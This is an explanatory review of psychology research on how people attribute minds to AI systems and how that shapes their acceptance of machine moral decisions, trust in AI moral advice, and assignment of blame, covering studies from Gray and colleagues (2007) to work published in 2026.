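# How perceived machine minds affect acceptance of AI moral judgments and the assignment of blame

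## What does it mean to see a mind in a machine, and how is it measured?

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities, such as planning, remembering or feeling pain, to another being or thing, whether or not it has them. People perceive minds in neighbours and dogs and, to varying degrees, in companies, gods and computer programs. Much of the research on machines examines whether people's beliefs about a program's mind affect their willingness to let it make decisions about someone's freedom, health or safety, and whom they blame if a decision it took part in does harm.

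Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate, among other things, the risk that police will arrest a defendant again within two years. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in 2016. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) recounts that the program made as many mistakes about Black defendants as about white ones, but was more likely to underestimate the risk for white defendants and overestimate it for Black defendants.

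Suppose a judge relies on a program's mistaken score and keeps someone in jail. People can ask whether software should have had any part in the decision, which they can answer before anything goes wrong. They can also ask who is to blame for the wrongful detention: the judge, the court that adopted the program, the company that built it, or the program itself. Someone who thinks the software should never have been used may blame the court for using it without blaming the software at all.

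### The 2007 mind survey

Most current measures derive from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The survey tested an assumption researchers generally made, that things differ only in how much mind they have. It presented thirteen characters: seven living humans (from a fetus to the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Each respondent picked one of eighteen mental capacities, such as hunger or self-control, and marked on a five-point scale which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys.

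Gray and colleagues used these answers to compute each character's average on each capacity, then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. Characters that ranked high on fear, for instance, also tended to rank high on pain. Principal components analysis, a method for finding the few underlying scores that best reproduce such a pattern, yielded two. The first, experience, is the capacity to feel. It covered eleven capacities, most clearly hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, agency, is the capacity to think, plan and act. It covered seven, most clearly self-control, morality and memory.

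Experience and agency are less distinct than their names suggest. The larger component alone accounted for 88% of the variance and the smaller for 8%, so a single scale of "more mind" would describe most of the variation in the ratings. Several capacities also correlated almost equally with both dimensions. Consciousness had a loading (its correlation with a dimension) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought had loadings of 0.68 and 0.73. But a single scale would not capture a character like God, to whom respondents gave much agency and little experience.

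The robot Kismet was another such character. Respondents rated it between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency and close to the dead woman on experience, according to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). Respondents saw only a photograph and a short text, which called Kismet "sociable" and said it reads people's social signals and answers with "his own". This description may have raised the ratings slightly.

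Gray and colleagues had people compare two characters at a time. They asked which one "is more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain", for example, and which is more capable of making plans and working toward a goal. Later researchers mostly asked about one entity at a time. Ladak and colleagues used sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). One of their agency items was "To what extent can this entity exercise self-control?", and one experience item was the same question about pleasure.

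### From kinds of mind to moral roles

Some of the 2007 respondents made a personal judgment about the characters instead of rating a capacity. Their ranking of which characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). The ranking of which characters would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Each correlation rests on only thirteen data points, one per character. The agency scale also includes "telling right from wrong", so some of the link between agency and deserving punishment comes from the choice of items.

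Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, turned the pattern into a general theory. They proposed that people understand every wrong through a template with two roles, an agent who intends harm and a patient (in the philosophical sense of one who is acted on) who suffers it. People treat a being as a moral agent, which can bear responsibility, if they perceive agency in it, and as a moral patient, which has a claim to protection, if they perceive experience. A puppy is only a patient, so we protect it from harm but don't accuse it of injustice. A corporation has the opposite profile, with responsibilities and few rights. The theory implies that a robot like Kismet, which people see as having moderate agency and almost no experience, should attract some blame and very little concern.

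This scheme does not obviously require a moral judge to have feelings, but some of the evidence that Gray, Young and Waytz collect suggests that feelings matter to moral judgment. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that supports social emotion, can blunt empathy while leaving general intellect intact, and patients with such damage are more likely than others to judge it acceptable to harm someone in a moral dilemma. People who score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire attribute less experience to adults, children and animals. Onlookers might well suspect that a machine that plans capably but feels nothing would have similarly skewed moral judgment. The clinical findings do not show whether they would, because they concern how people with blunted emotions judge others' actions, rather than what the public thinks of an unfeeling judge.

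The roles of the two dimensions, agency and experience, overlap in ratings of actual AI systems. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each of 14 AIs to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility the AI would deserve for a bad outcome. Perceived experience predicted the answers about as strongly as perceived agency did.

### Are two dimensions enough?

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) make the best-known objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, where they call the two-dimension conclusion premature. The 2007 analysis examined differences between characters, so it can show how people think a frog differs from God or a robot, but not necessarily how they divide up mental life itself. In their own four studies, Weisman and colleagues found three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind, each mixing elements of agency and experience.

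Models of mind perception differ in how many dimensions they have. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle that separates affective capacities, social and moral capacities, and capacities for dealing with reality. Ladak and colleagues list models with one, three and five dimensions, but use two dimensions in their own study.

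This disagreement matters in practice for machines because the 2007 scale counts hunger, pride and embarrassment alike as experience. People might object to a program making bail decisions because it cannot feel shame or sympathy, but few would object because it cannot feel hunger. The three-way scheme separates these capacities, which a single experience score cannot do. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, people credited language models most with capacities of the mind, less with those of the heart and least with those of the body. The two-dimension scale is still the field's standard measure, partly because it is short and partly because so many results already use it.

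### Where people place today's chatbots

The widest recent survey is by Ladak and colleagues, who had 975 US adults rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities. The AIs' agency ratings ranged from 22 out of 100 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AIs' experience ratings were between 5 and 17, and ChatGPT's did not differ significantly from the rock's.

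Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found that people rated ChatGPT low on experience. But the study's 529 participants rated it above infants, animals and robots, and below only adults, on a factor called Thinking, whereas Ladak's respondents had put ChatGPT's agency below an ant's. The most likely explanation is that the two studies' questions measured somewhat different kinds of agency. Ladak's two agency items are about pursuing goals and exercising self-control, and a person can easily believe that a chatbot thinks well without believing that it wants anything or restrains itself.

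Results from 2026 show the same pattern. In Banks and Li's study, visitors to fairs, shops and a museum rated AI in general 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After talking with an AI companion for fifteen minutes, they rated that companion 3.92 and 2.29, so direct contact did not make it seem more minded than AI in general. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans about the generative AI they use in daily life, and 66% chose zero for both pain and pleasure.

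A minority of people see much more mind in machines than the average person does. In a national survey by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), one in five US adults believed in 2023 that some existing AI systems were sentient. People who deny that machines have minds differ in which capacities they think are missing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, asked participants whether chatbots are responsible for what they do. In response, 39% reasoned that a chatbot is only programmed code and cannot act independently, which denies it agency. Another 30% said that it has no consciousness or real understanding.

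### What the studies ask people to judge

Research on moral reactions to AI uses several outcome measures, and treating them as one causes much confusion. In the bail case, each measure would be a separate question.

| Measure | The question it puts |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Is it permissible for a program to decide who stays in jail before trial? |
| Trust | Do you expect the program to decide such cases well? |
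| Agreement | Was it right to jail this defendant? |
| Blame | How much does each party deserve criticism for the wrongful detention? |
| Responsibility | Who has to answer for what happened? |
| Liability | Who must pay compensation under the law? |

A person can agree with a ruling and still object to a program making it. People can also trust a system's accuracy but think a human should make the decision. Following a recommendation is also separate, because it is a behavior rather than a reported opinion.

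Responsibility is the loosest of these terms. It can mean having caused the harm, having had a duty to prevent it, or having to put it right, and unlike blame, it can apply to good outcomes. Liability is the narrowest term. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under current American tort law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone, however much a juror blames it. Their study uses "blame" interchangeably with legal fault, but other researchers define the terms differently. The wording of a study's questions is therefore a better guide to what it measured than the label in its title.

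### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. Researchers write versions of the story that differ in one detail. For example, half the participants might read that a judge refused bail and the other half that a program did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups should be similar on average in age, politics and attitude to technology. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail caused the difference.

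But a program differs from a judge in more than its apparent mind: it is faster, perhaps more consistent, and cannot be dismissed for misconduct. Comparing the two therefore shows that people react differently to them, but not why. To isolate the effect of perceived mind, researchers have to keep the machine the same and vary only how they describe its capacities. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI presented as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience raised moral concern for the AI more than autonomy did, while autonomy made it seem more threatening than sentience did. Readers who learned that an AI could feel also came to see it as more autonomous, so even a carefully written vignette may shift both perceptions when its author meant to shift only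 one.

Many studies measure how much mind people see in an AI without manipulating it, then report that it correlates with their moral judgments. Such a correlation does not show that one causes the other. For example, the University of Waterloo reported that frequent users of ChatGPT were more inclined than occasional users to think it conscious. One of the researchers took this to mean that conversation may create the impression of a mind. It is just as possible that people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT enjoy the conversations more and therefore use it more.

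The theory of Gray, Young and Waytz predicts that blaming a machine can also lead people to see more mind in it. They hold that people who see a suffering victim look for an agent, so anger about a harm could lead someone to find intention in the machine that caused it. A habit of choosing high numbers would also raise ratings of both blame and mind. Nguyen and colleagues asked about mind only after participants had assigned fault, and they asked about the AI that participants use every day rather than the one in the story. The weak correlations they found therefore provide little evidence about the mind people saw in the AI they were judging. Mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through a measured variable and a remainder, does not solve these problems, because participants still choose their own mind ratings.

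Changing people's beliefs about machine minds and checking for effects is more informative. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos or none. Those who watched a video presenting language models as companions rated the models' mental capacities at 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. (Stone, who instead varied the metaphors in a news story, found no effect on such ratings.) In Chen and colleagues' follow-up with 604 people, the videos again shifted beliefs, but participants' overall reliance on a chatbot's answers to factual questions did not change. The shift in belief was small and the test covered only factual questions, so moral judgments might respond differently.

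## Do people reject machine moral decisions because machines seem to lack minds?

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of whether people think a machine should make decisions on which someone's life or freedom depends. Bigman and Gray proposed that people object at least partly because machines seem unable to think fully or to feel. Their participants, mostly recruited online in the United States and Canada, read about invented systems with names like CompNet and HealthComp. The paper appeared four years before ChatGPT, so its results reflect reactions to an earlier idea of AI, a statistical computer that makes one grave decision by itself.

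These studies measured acceptance as permissibility. Participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them (reverse-scored). Bigman and Gray defined aversion as rating a machine lower than an adult human, so people could be averse to a machine and still find it fairly acceptable.

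The driving study came close to that. About 240 people read about a new car model in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated the human driver 4.33 and the program 2.80, which is just below the midpoint of the scale.

People were much less accepting of a computer that decided parole. About 240 other participants read that parole decisions were made either by CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use, or by a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Permissibility ratings averaged 1.80 for the computer and 3.42 for the committee. Participants also rated twelve mental capacities, six for agency and six for experience. CompNet averaged 2.73 on agency and 1.20 on experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

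The committee and CompNet differed in more than whether they seemed to have minds. The committee had several members, some of whom represented the public, while CompNet was a single machine. Participants also read that a prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony matter in parole decisions, which may have led them to look for a decider that can respond to emotion.

### Splitting the parole effect

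Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the objection to CompNet was statistically associated with its lower mind ratings. They coded the machine as 1 and the committee as -1. Because these codes are two units apart, each effect reported here is half the difference between the machine's and the committee's average ratings. The 1.62-point gap in permissibility corresponds to a total effect of about -0.80, and the gaps in mind ratings to effects of -0.57 for agency and -1.25 for experience.

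Next, the analysis compares people who read about the same decider to estimate how much permissibility rises with each extra point of perceived agency, holding perceived experience constant, and then does the same for experience. Multiplying each slope by the machine's shortfall on that dimension gives the part of the effect that runs through it. For agency, a slope of about 0.68 times -0.57 gives -0.39. For experience, a slope of about 0.07 times -1.25 gives -0.09. The remaining -0.32 of the total effect of -0.80 runs through neither dimension. By this arithmetic, perceived mind accounts for 60% of the objection to the parole computer.

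The two labels in the published split may be swapped, however, which would explain its odd standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) and mean that experience, not agency, accounted for most of the parole effect. The standard error is 0.13 for the agency part and only 0.04 for the experience part. In all of the paper's other comparisons of a human with a machine, the experience part is the less certain one, and a sample of 240 people whose ratings varied this much would be unlikely to give such a precise estimate of it.

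### When people know how the decision turned out

When people rate a decision that has not been made yet, they may expect the machine to decide badly. Bigman and Gray therefore wrote stories in which a human and a machine make the same choice with the same result. In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy named Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a machine called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies.

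In the military story, a drone over Baghdad detects a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which fails to kill him but kills four children on their way to school. In a later version of each story with a better ending, Jason recovered, or the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders.

The table gives the average permissibility ratings and the mediation results for each comparison. An asterisk marks a part of the effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

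| Decision and outcome | Machine | Human | Total effect | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, outcome open | 1.80 | 3.42 | -0.80 | -0.39 | -0.09 | -0.32 |
| Surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | -0.45 | -0.23 | -0.37 | 0.16* |
| Drone strike, children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | -0.64 | -0.10 | -0.43 | -0.11* |
| Same strike, text silent on compassion | 1.65 | 2.77 | -0.56 | -0.21 | -0.27 | -0.08* |
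| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | -0.81 | -0.25 | -0.38 | -0.19 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | -0.36 | -0.33 | -0.18* | 0.15* |

Fear of bad results cannot be the whole explanation, because good outcomes helped humans and machines about equally. In the study that compared both endings of the drone strike, the better ending raised average permissibility from 2.37 to 3.08, and the gap between colonel and computer did not change reliably. The surgery studies used separate samples and slightly different texts, but their averages suggest the size of the gap between human and machine. People found HealthComp about as acceptable when it saved the boy (2.71) as they found Dr. Jones when the boy died (2.81).

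In four of the six comparisons, the remaining gap is not distinguishable from zero, so differences in perceived mind could in principle explain the entire gap. But the relative contributions of agency and experience vary between studies. In the first drone study, experience accounted for about four times as much of the effect as agency. When the surgery succeeded, agency accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the contribution of experience was no longer significant.

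There is only weak evidence that people want a decider with feelings only when something goes wrong. The first surgery text described HealthComp as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and Dr. Jones as having plenty of it. The text about the successful surgery omitted these descriptions, so the wording changed along with the outcome. The parts of the effect attributed to experience in the two surgery studies, -0.37 and -0.18, are also so uncertain that chance could explain the difference between them. The wording was not essential to the role of experience, since in the drone results experience still accounted for a significant part of the effect after Bigman and Gray removed the lines about compassion.

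### Attempts to make the machine acceptable

The remaining studies tested ways to reduce the aversion. In one, which gave the machine a smaller role, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people thus preferred to include an artificial moral advisor, a system that recommends what is right while a person makes the decision. Whether people trust such advice and whether they follow it are separate questions. The 32 who chose the doctor alone did not necessarily find the advice impermissible.

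In another study, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp before judging whether it should decide about the surgery. In one version the system had an expressionless computer voice and said it had no emotions, while in the other it had an expressive voice and said it could feel. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce.

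A mediation analysis of the voice study suggested that opposing effects had largely cancelled out. The expressive voice increased acceptance by 0.16 through higher perceived agency and by 0.12 through higher perceived experience, but its remaining effect was -0.21, so the total was close to zero. Bigman and Gray suggested that the remaining effect reflects the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about a machine that seems almost human. People might accept a machine more because it appears to feel, but also find it disturbing for that reason.

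The results on expertise depended heavily on how the question was asked. In one experiment, 201 people chose between a doctor, Dr. Jones, and a machine, HealthComp, after reading each one's success rate. When both rates were 75%, 7% of people chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. In the second case, more than a quarter still preferred the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions would fail five times as often.

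In the other experiment, each participant rated only one decider, either HealthComp or Dr. Jones, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All participants read that doctors average 75%. HealthComp no longer had an advantage, averaging 2.49 across both success rates, compared with 2.94 for Dr. Jones. The higher success rate made no significant difference for either. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, below the 2.94 for Dr. Jones with a 75% rate, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

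A 95% success rate did not help the doctor either, so people were not discounting the machine's skill in particular. People probably give a success rate more weight when they see it beside a lower one. The two experiments also asked different questions. Choosing between deciders forces people to weigh an objection to machines against a child's chances, while rating permissibility lets them state the objection without giving anything up. A hospital that asks patients whether a computer may make such decisions could therefore get a different answer from one that shows them both success rates and asks them to choose.

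### Changing the apparent mind

Mediation analysis relies on the mind ratings that participants happen to give, but Bigman and Gray also ran a study that randomly varied how much mind a human decision-maker was described as having. In it, 485 people read about Colonel Jones, who was deciding on a risky drone strike and was described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants rated it more permissible for him to make the decision when his agency was high (an average of 3.27) than when it was low (2.71), and when his experience was high (3.24) than when it was low (2.76). Both dimensions therefore affect whether people think a human should make such a decision. The same need not hold for machines, because people expect compassion from an officer but not from a computer.

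Two other groups varied how much mind the machine appeared to have. Young and Monroe (2019), in *Autonomous Morals*, studied self-driving cars in dilemmas where someone has to be sacrificed. Some descriptions used mentalistic language, as though the car had thoughts of its own. The more mind people inferred in the car, the more they accepted what it did. As with mediation, this link is based on how much mind people saw in the car rather than on which description they read.

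Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varied agency and experience separately. They analysed answers from 625 people in the UK, who each read about a character called Alice. Alice was either a human or one of four versions of a machine, which combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her actions were in nine stories. In one, she operates an excavator and unknowingly digs through a grave. In another, she gives smaller raises to female employees.

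The researchers used these ratings to fit equations that predict wrongness from harm, intention and the product of the two. Earlier work had suggested that people judge machines more by outcomes and humans more by intentions, and the equations confirmed this. They also showed that people judge machines with more apparent agency more like humans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted wrongness of causing maximum harm completely unintentionally is 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a high-agency machine and 0.58 for a low-agency one. When the harm is fully intentional, the figures are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80.

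Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the gap between the human and machine equations was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones. Zhang and colleagues gave no margin of error for either figure. They found no effect of experience that appeared in both of their statistical models. They note that guilt or remorse might matter even if experience as a whole does not, but they could not test this because they described feeling only in broad terms.

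So agency was the dimension that made people judge the machine more like a human. That is different from making people accept it. More agency made accidents more forgivable and deliberate harm worse, and participants never said whether a machine should have had Alice's job. (How perceived mind affects blame for wrongdoing is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots resemble humans more closely, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and liking drops sharply. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested whether it extends to moral judgment. In two experiments, with 150 people at a Finnish library and 398 online, participants read dilemmas in which killing one person could save several. Each dilemma appeared beside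 a picture of the decider: a man, Honda's plainly mechanical robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or an image that blended Sonny with a human face.

In both experiments, participants rated decisions as more moral when the man or Asimo made them than when the two eerie robots made the same decisions. Perceived agency cannot easily explain this difference, because the three robots scored almost the same on agency in separate ratings of the pictures, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 7.

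Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people do not object to robots' moral decisions as such, since participants rated Asimo's decisions about as highly as the man's. These participants judged the decision itself, whereas Bigman and Gray's 2018 studies asked whether a machine should be the one to decide, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Bigman and Gray found that people objected to a machine deciding even when its decision had saved a child.

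In a larger follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed 624 people full-body photographs of a human or one of four robots. When the decider sacrificed one person to save more, the creepier robots again received lower ratings. When the decider refused to cause harm, the creepier robots received higher ratings than the others. This reversal was not among the preregistered predictions.

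This experiment also measured creepiness and perceived mind, the two proposed explanations. Adjusting for creepiness shrank the dip for sacrificial decisions by about a third, and the dip was no longer significant. Adjusting for perceived mind barely changed it. The creepiest robot, a lifelike android, also had mind ratings close to the human's, so its low standing cannot have come from a lack of apparent mind. These findings favour creepiness over perceived mind as the source of the dip, but most results were close to the threshold of significance, and neither adjustment removed the reversed pattern for refusals.

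The unease may also require realistic images. In a second experiment, Laakasuo showed 221 library visitors computer-generated faces ranging from human to robot, and the visitors' judgments did not differ across the faces. An emotional voice and an eerie photograph might disturb people in different ways, so these picture studies only indirectly support the uncanny-valley explanation of the HealthComp recording.

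Laakasuo raised a broader objection to the idea that people have a general aversion to machines making moral decisions. In earlier experiments, people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. However, they accepted it when either a human or a robot nurse disobeyed orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. If people objected to any decision-maker without a mind, they should have objected to the machine in both cases. They may instead worry more about a machine that uses force against someone than about one that refuses to.

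### What newer work changes

The low ratings in the survey by Ladak and colleagues show that the mind gap Bigman and Gray described has not closed. But participants can now talk with a machine before they judge it, and they have their own experience of using one.

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each participant spent about six minutes talking about personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. Some participants then read a moral dilemma in which lives were at risk, and others read one involving lesser harm. The chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm at all.

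Tone by itself had little effect on how much moral agency or moral emotion people saw in the chatbot, but its effect depended on how well it suited the situation. When the stakes were low, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. When lives were at risk, they saw more agency and emotion in the formal one, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save others. They also saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that accepted this trade-off than in one that refused it, perhaps because they read the choice as concern for the people it would save.

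This result may also explain why HealthComp's emotional voice failed. Zhang and Zhao's participants preferred a formal manner in cases like a life-or-death operation, so an expressive voice may have seemed out of place without being eerie. The result also shows that a warm tone is an unreliable way to manipulate perceived feeling. However, this experiment measured trust in an advisor, and people may hold a machine that decides alone to a different standard.

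Recent models differ from CompNet most obviously in ability, and people seem to draw moral conclusions from that. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies from 2026 with 3,895 participants. Three of the studies defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, good or bad. Participants who read about a more intelligent AI still expected it to understand moral norms better and to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

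The second inference, that a more intelligent AI will be more motivated to act morally, is surprising. Intelligence could plausibly bring a better grasp of moral rules, but it need not bring a motive to follow them, according to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. When an AI's intelligence suddenly increased, people rated its moral motivation 1.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary) higher, compared with 0.56 for a human who underwent the same change. People often trusted the AI more as well, but they did not reliably see it as less dangerous.

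If people infer good motives from ability, they could become more accepting of machine decisions as AI systems become more capable, even if nobody comes to believe that the systems feel anything. Myers and Everett asked about trust and danger, not permissibility, so their findings make this plausible but don't test it. The lasting sense of danger also suggests that a very capable machine may seem well-meaning but still too risky to put in charge.

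The results differ even more from those of 2018 when decisions have real consequences. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), people could either make a real charitable donation decision themselves or delegate it. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another human, the opposite of what a general aversion to machines in moral matters would predict.

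Choosing to delegate a donation decision to an AI may not show simple approval, because delegating made people feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI, and some may have done it for that reason. A donation is also less serious than parole or a missile strike. Still, people who think machines should not make moral choices would be unlikely to give them one, and the findings suggest that such objections weaken when the choice is a burden and no one's life is at stake.

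### Why mediation and manipulation can disagree

The 2018 mediation results show that people who see less mind in a decider also find its decisions less permissible, and that this association statistically accounts for much of the gap between humans and machines. To conclude that perceiving less mind causes people to object, we must also assume that they first form a view of the decider's mind and then judge its right to decide.

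Some of the data suggest that approval of a decision also affects how much mind people attribute to the decider. In the drone study with two endings, participants attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89 out of 5) than when it failed (2.56), although the descriptions of the decider were the same. A strike's outcome cannot change the decider's mental capacities, so the ratings must partly reflect approval of the result. In Hüholt's study with real donations, people similarly adjusted their beliefs about the AI's capabilities in ways that justified delegating to it.

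If people who like a system rate it higher on both mind and permissibility, a mediation analysis will overestimate how strongly perceived mind raises permissibility. The parts of the effect that run through perceived mind will then be too large, and the estimate for the rest of the effect will shift in the opposite direction to compensate. The analysis of the voice study could therefore have credited the voice with gains it never produced, creating the apparent cancellation even if nobody found HealthComp uncanny.

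Another difficulty is that the estimated benefit of experience in the same drone study comes almost entirely from differences in how much feeling people saw in the colonel, who was human. Nearly everyone gave the computer, CompNet, the lowest possible experience score. Its ratings averaged 1.10 on a scale that starts at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the colonel's ratings varied about four times as much. Applying the estimate to computers therefore assumes what is in question, that apparent feeling would improve a machine's standing as it improves a person's.

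Manipulating perceived experience avoids the problem of self-chosen ratings, because participants are randomly assigned a voice. But an expressive voice also changes perceived agency, eeriness and appropriateness, so a null result can hide a real effect of experience. The voice also closed only a small part of the gap in perceived experience between HealthComp and Dr. Jones. It raised HealthComp's rating to 1.95, while Dr. Jones's was about 4.

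A rough calculation suggests that the voice study was too imprecise to reliably detect the effect that mediation predicts. In the study where Jason died, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with a permissibility rating about 0.26 points higher. At that rate, the 0.81-point rise in perceived experience in the voice study should add about 0.21 points. The observed gain was 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.28. This result is compatible with both the predicted gain and no gain, so the two methods disagree less than the headline findings suggest.

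The evidence is stronger for agency than for experience. Agency accounted for a significant part of the effect in every comparison between a human and a machine. It was also the dimension that changed judgments when Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned it to a machine, although they measured wrongness rather than permission to decide. Experience matters for a human officer, but no manipulation of a machine's apparent feelings has yet clearly increased acceptance. The largest shift in a machine's favour, from 7% to 72% of choices, came when its success rate improved and the description of its mind stayed the same.

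## Do people follow AI moral advice that they say they distrust?

Most people in Bigman and Gray's surgery study preferred to have the machine give moral advice and the doctor make the decision. But advice can affect people's decisions even when they say they distrust its source. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 compare what people say about AI moral advisors with how their judgments change after they read the advice, and the two often don't match.

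### What people say about AI advisors

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants read life-and-death dilemmas, each followed by a recommendation from a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding them. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. Some advisors gave utilitarian advice, which counts only total benefit, and recommended sacrificing one person to save more. Others rejected the sacrifice on the grounds that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

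Human and AI advisors gave the same recommendations, but participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They would also blame a person more for following an AI's advice than a human's. Ratings of the AI still tended to fall above the midpoint of the scale, so the distrust was relative. Participants who agreed with an advisor were also less confident that they would agree with it again if it was an AI. Myers and Everett take this to mean that people see good advice from an AI as more like a fluke.

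Participants trusted utilitarian advisors of both types less when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as in the baby dilemma, but not when it was a side effect, as in the gas dilemma. Part of this difference came from disagreement with the advice, because more participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases. After adjusting for each participant's own view, Myers and Everett found that advisors who rejected the sacrifice were trusted more in both kinds of dilemma.

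The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for strangers or keeping her lonely mother company after an operation. People trusted utilitarian advisors less in these dilemmas too, but their disagreement with the advice explained the difference. In the sacrifice dilemmas, people still trusted utilitarian advisors less after adjustment for disagreement, and the difference was larger for human advisors than for AI ones.

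Participants' expectations may explain why they judged the AI less harshly. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In the last study, 377 people saw the recommendations of four unlabelled advisors, and 48.5% picked the one that always favoured the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI. People may therefore distrust AI advisors partly because of the moral theory they expect a machine to apply. That expectation could depend on perceived mind if people assume that something without feelings can only count lives, but Myers and Everett did not measure this.

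Lower trust in AI moral advisors extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. This suggests that utilitarian advice reduced trust in AI advisors more than in human ones, the opposite of the British result. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's trust in an AI's verdict and willingness to act on it depended on their prior moral beliefs and on how positively they viewed AI in general.

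### What they think of the advice when the source is hidden

People often prefer a machine's moral reasoning when they do not know a machine produced it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, is or is not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. The other was a highly rated answer from a pool written by 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course. Participants judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, agreed with them more, and thought their author was more virtuous. They saw no reliable difference in compassion.

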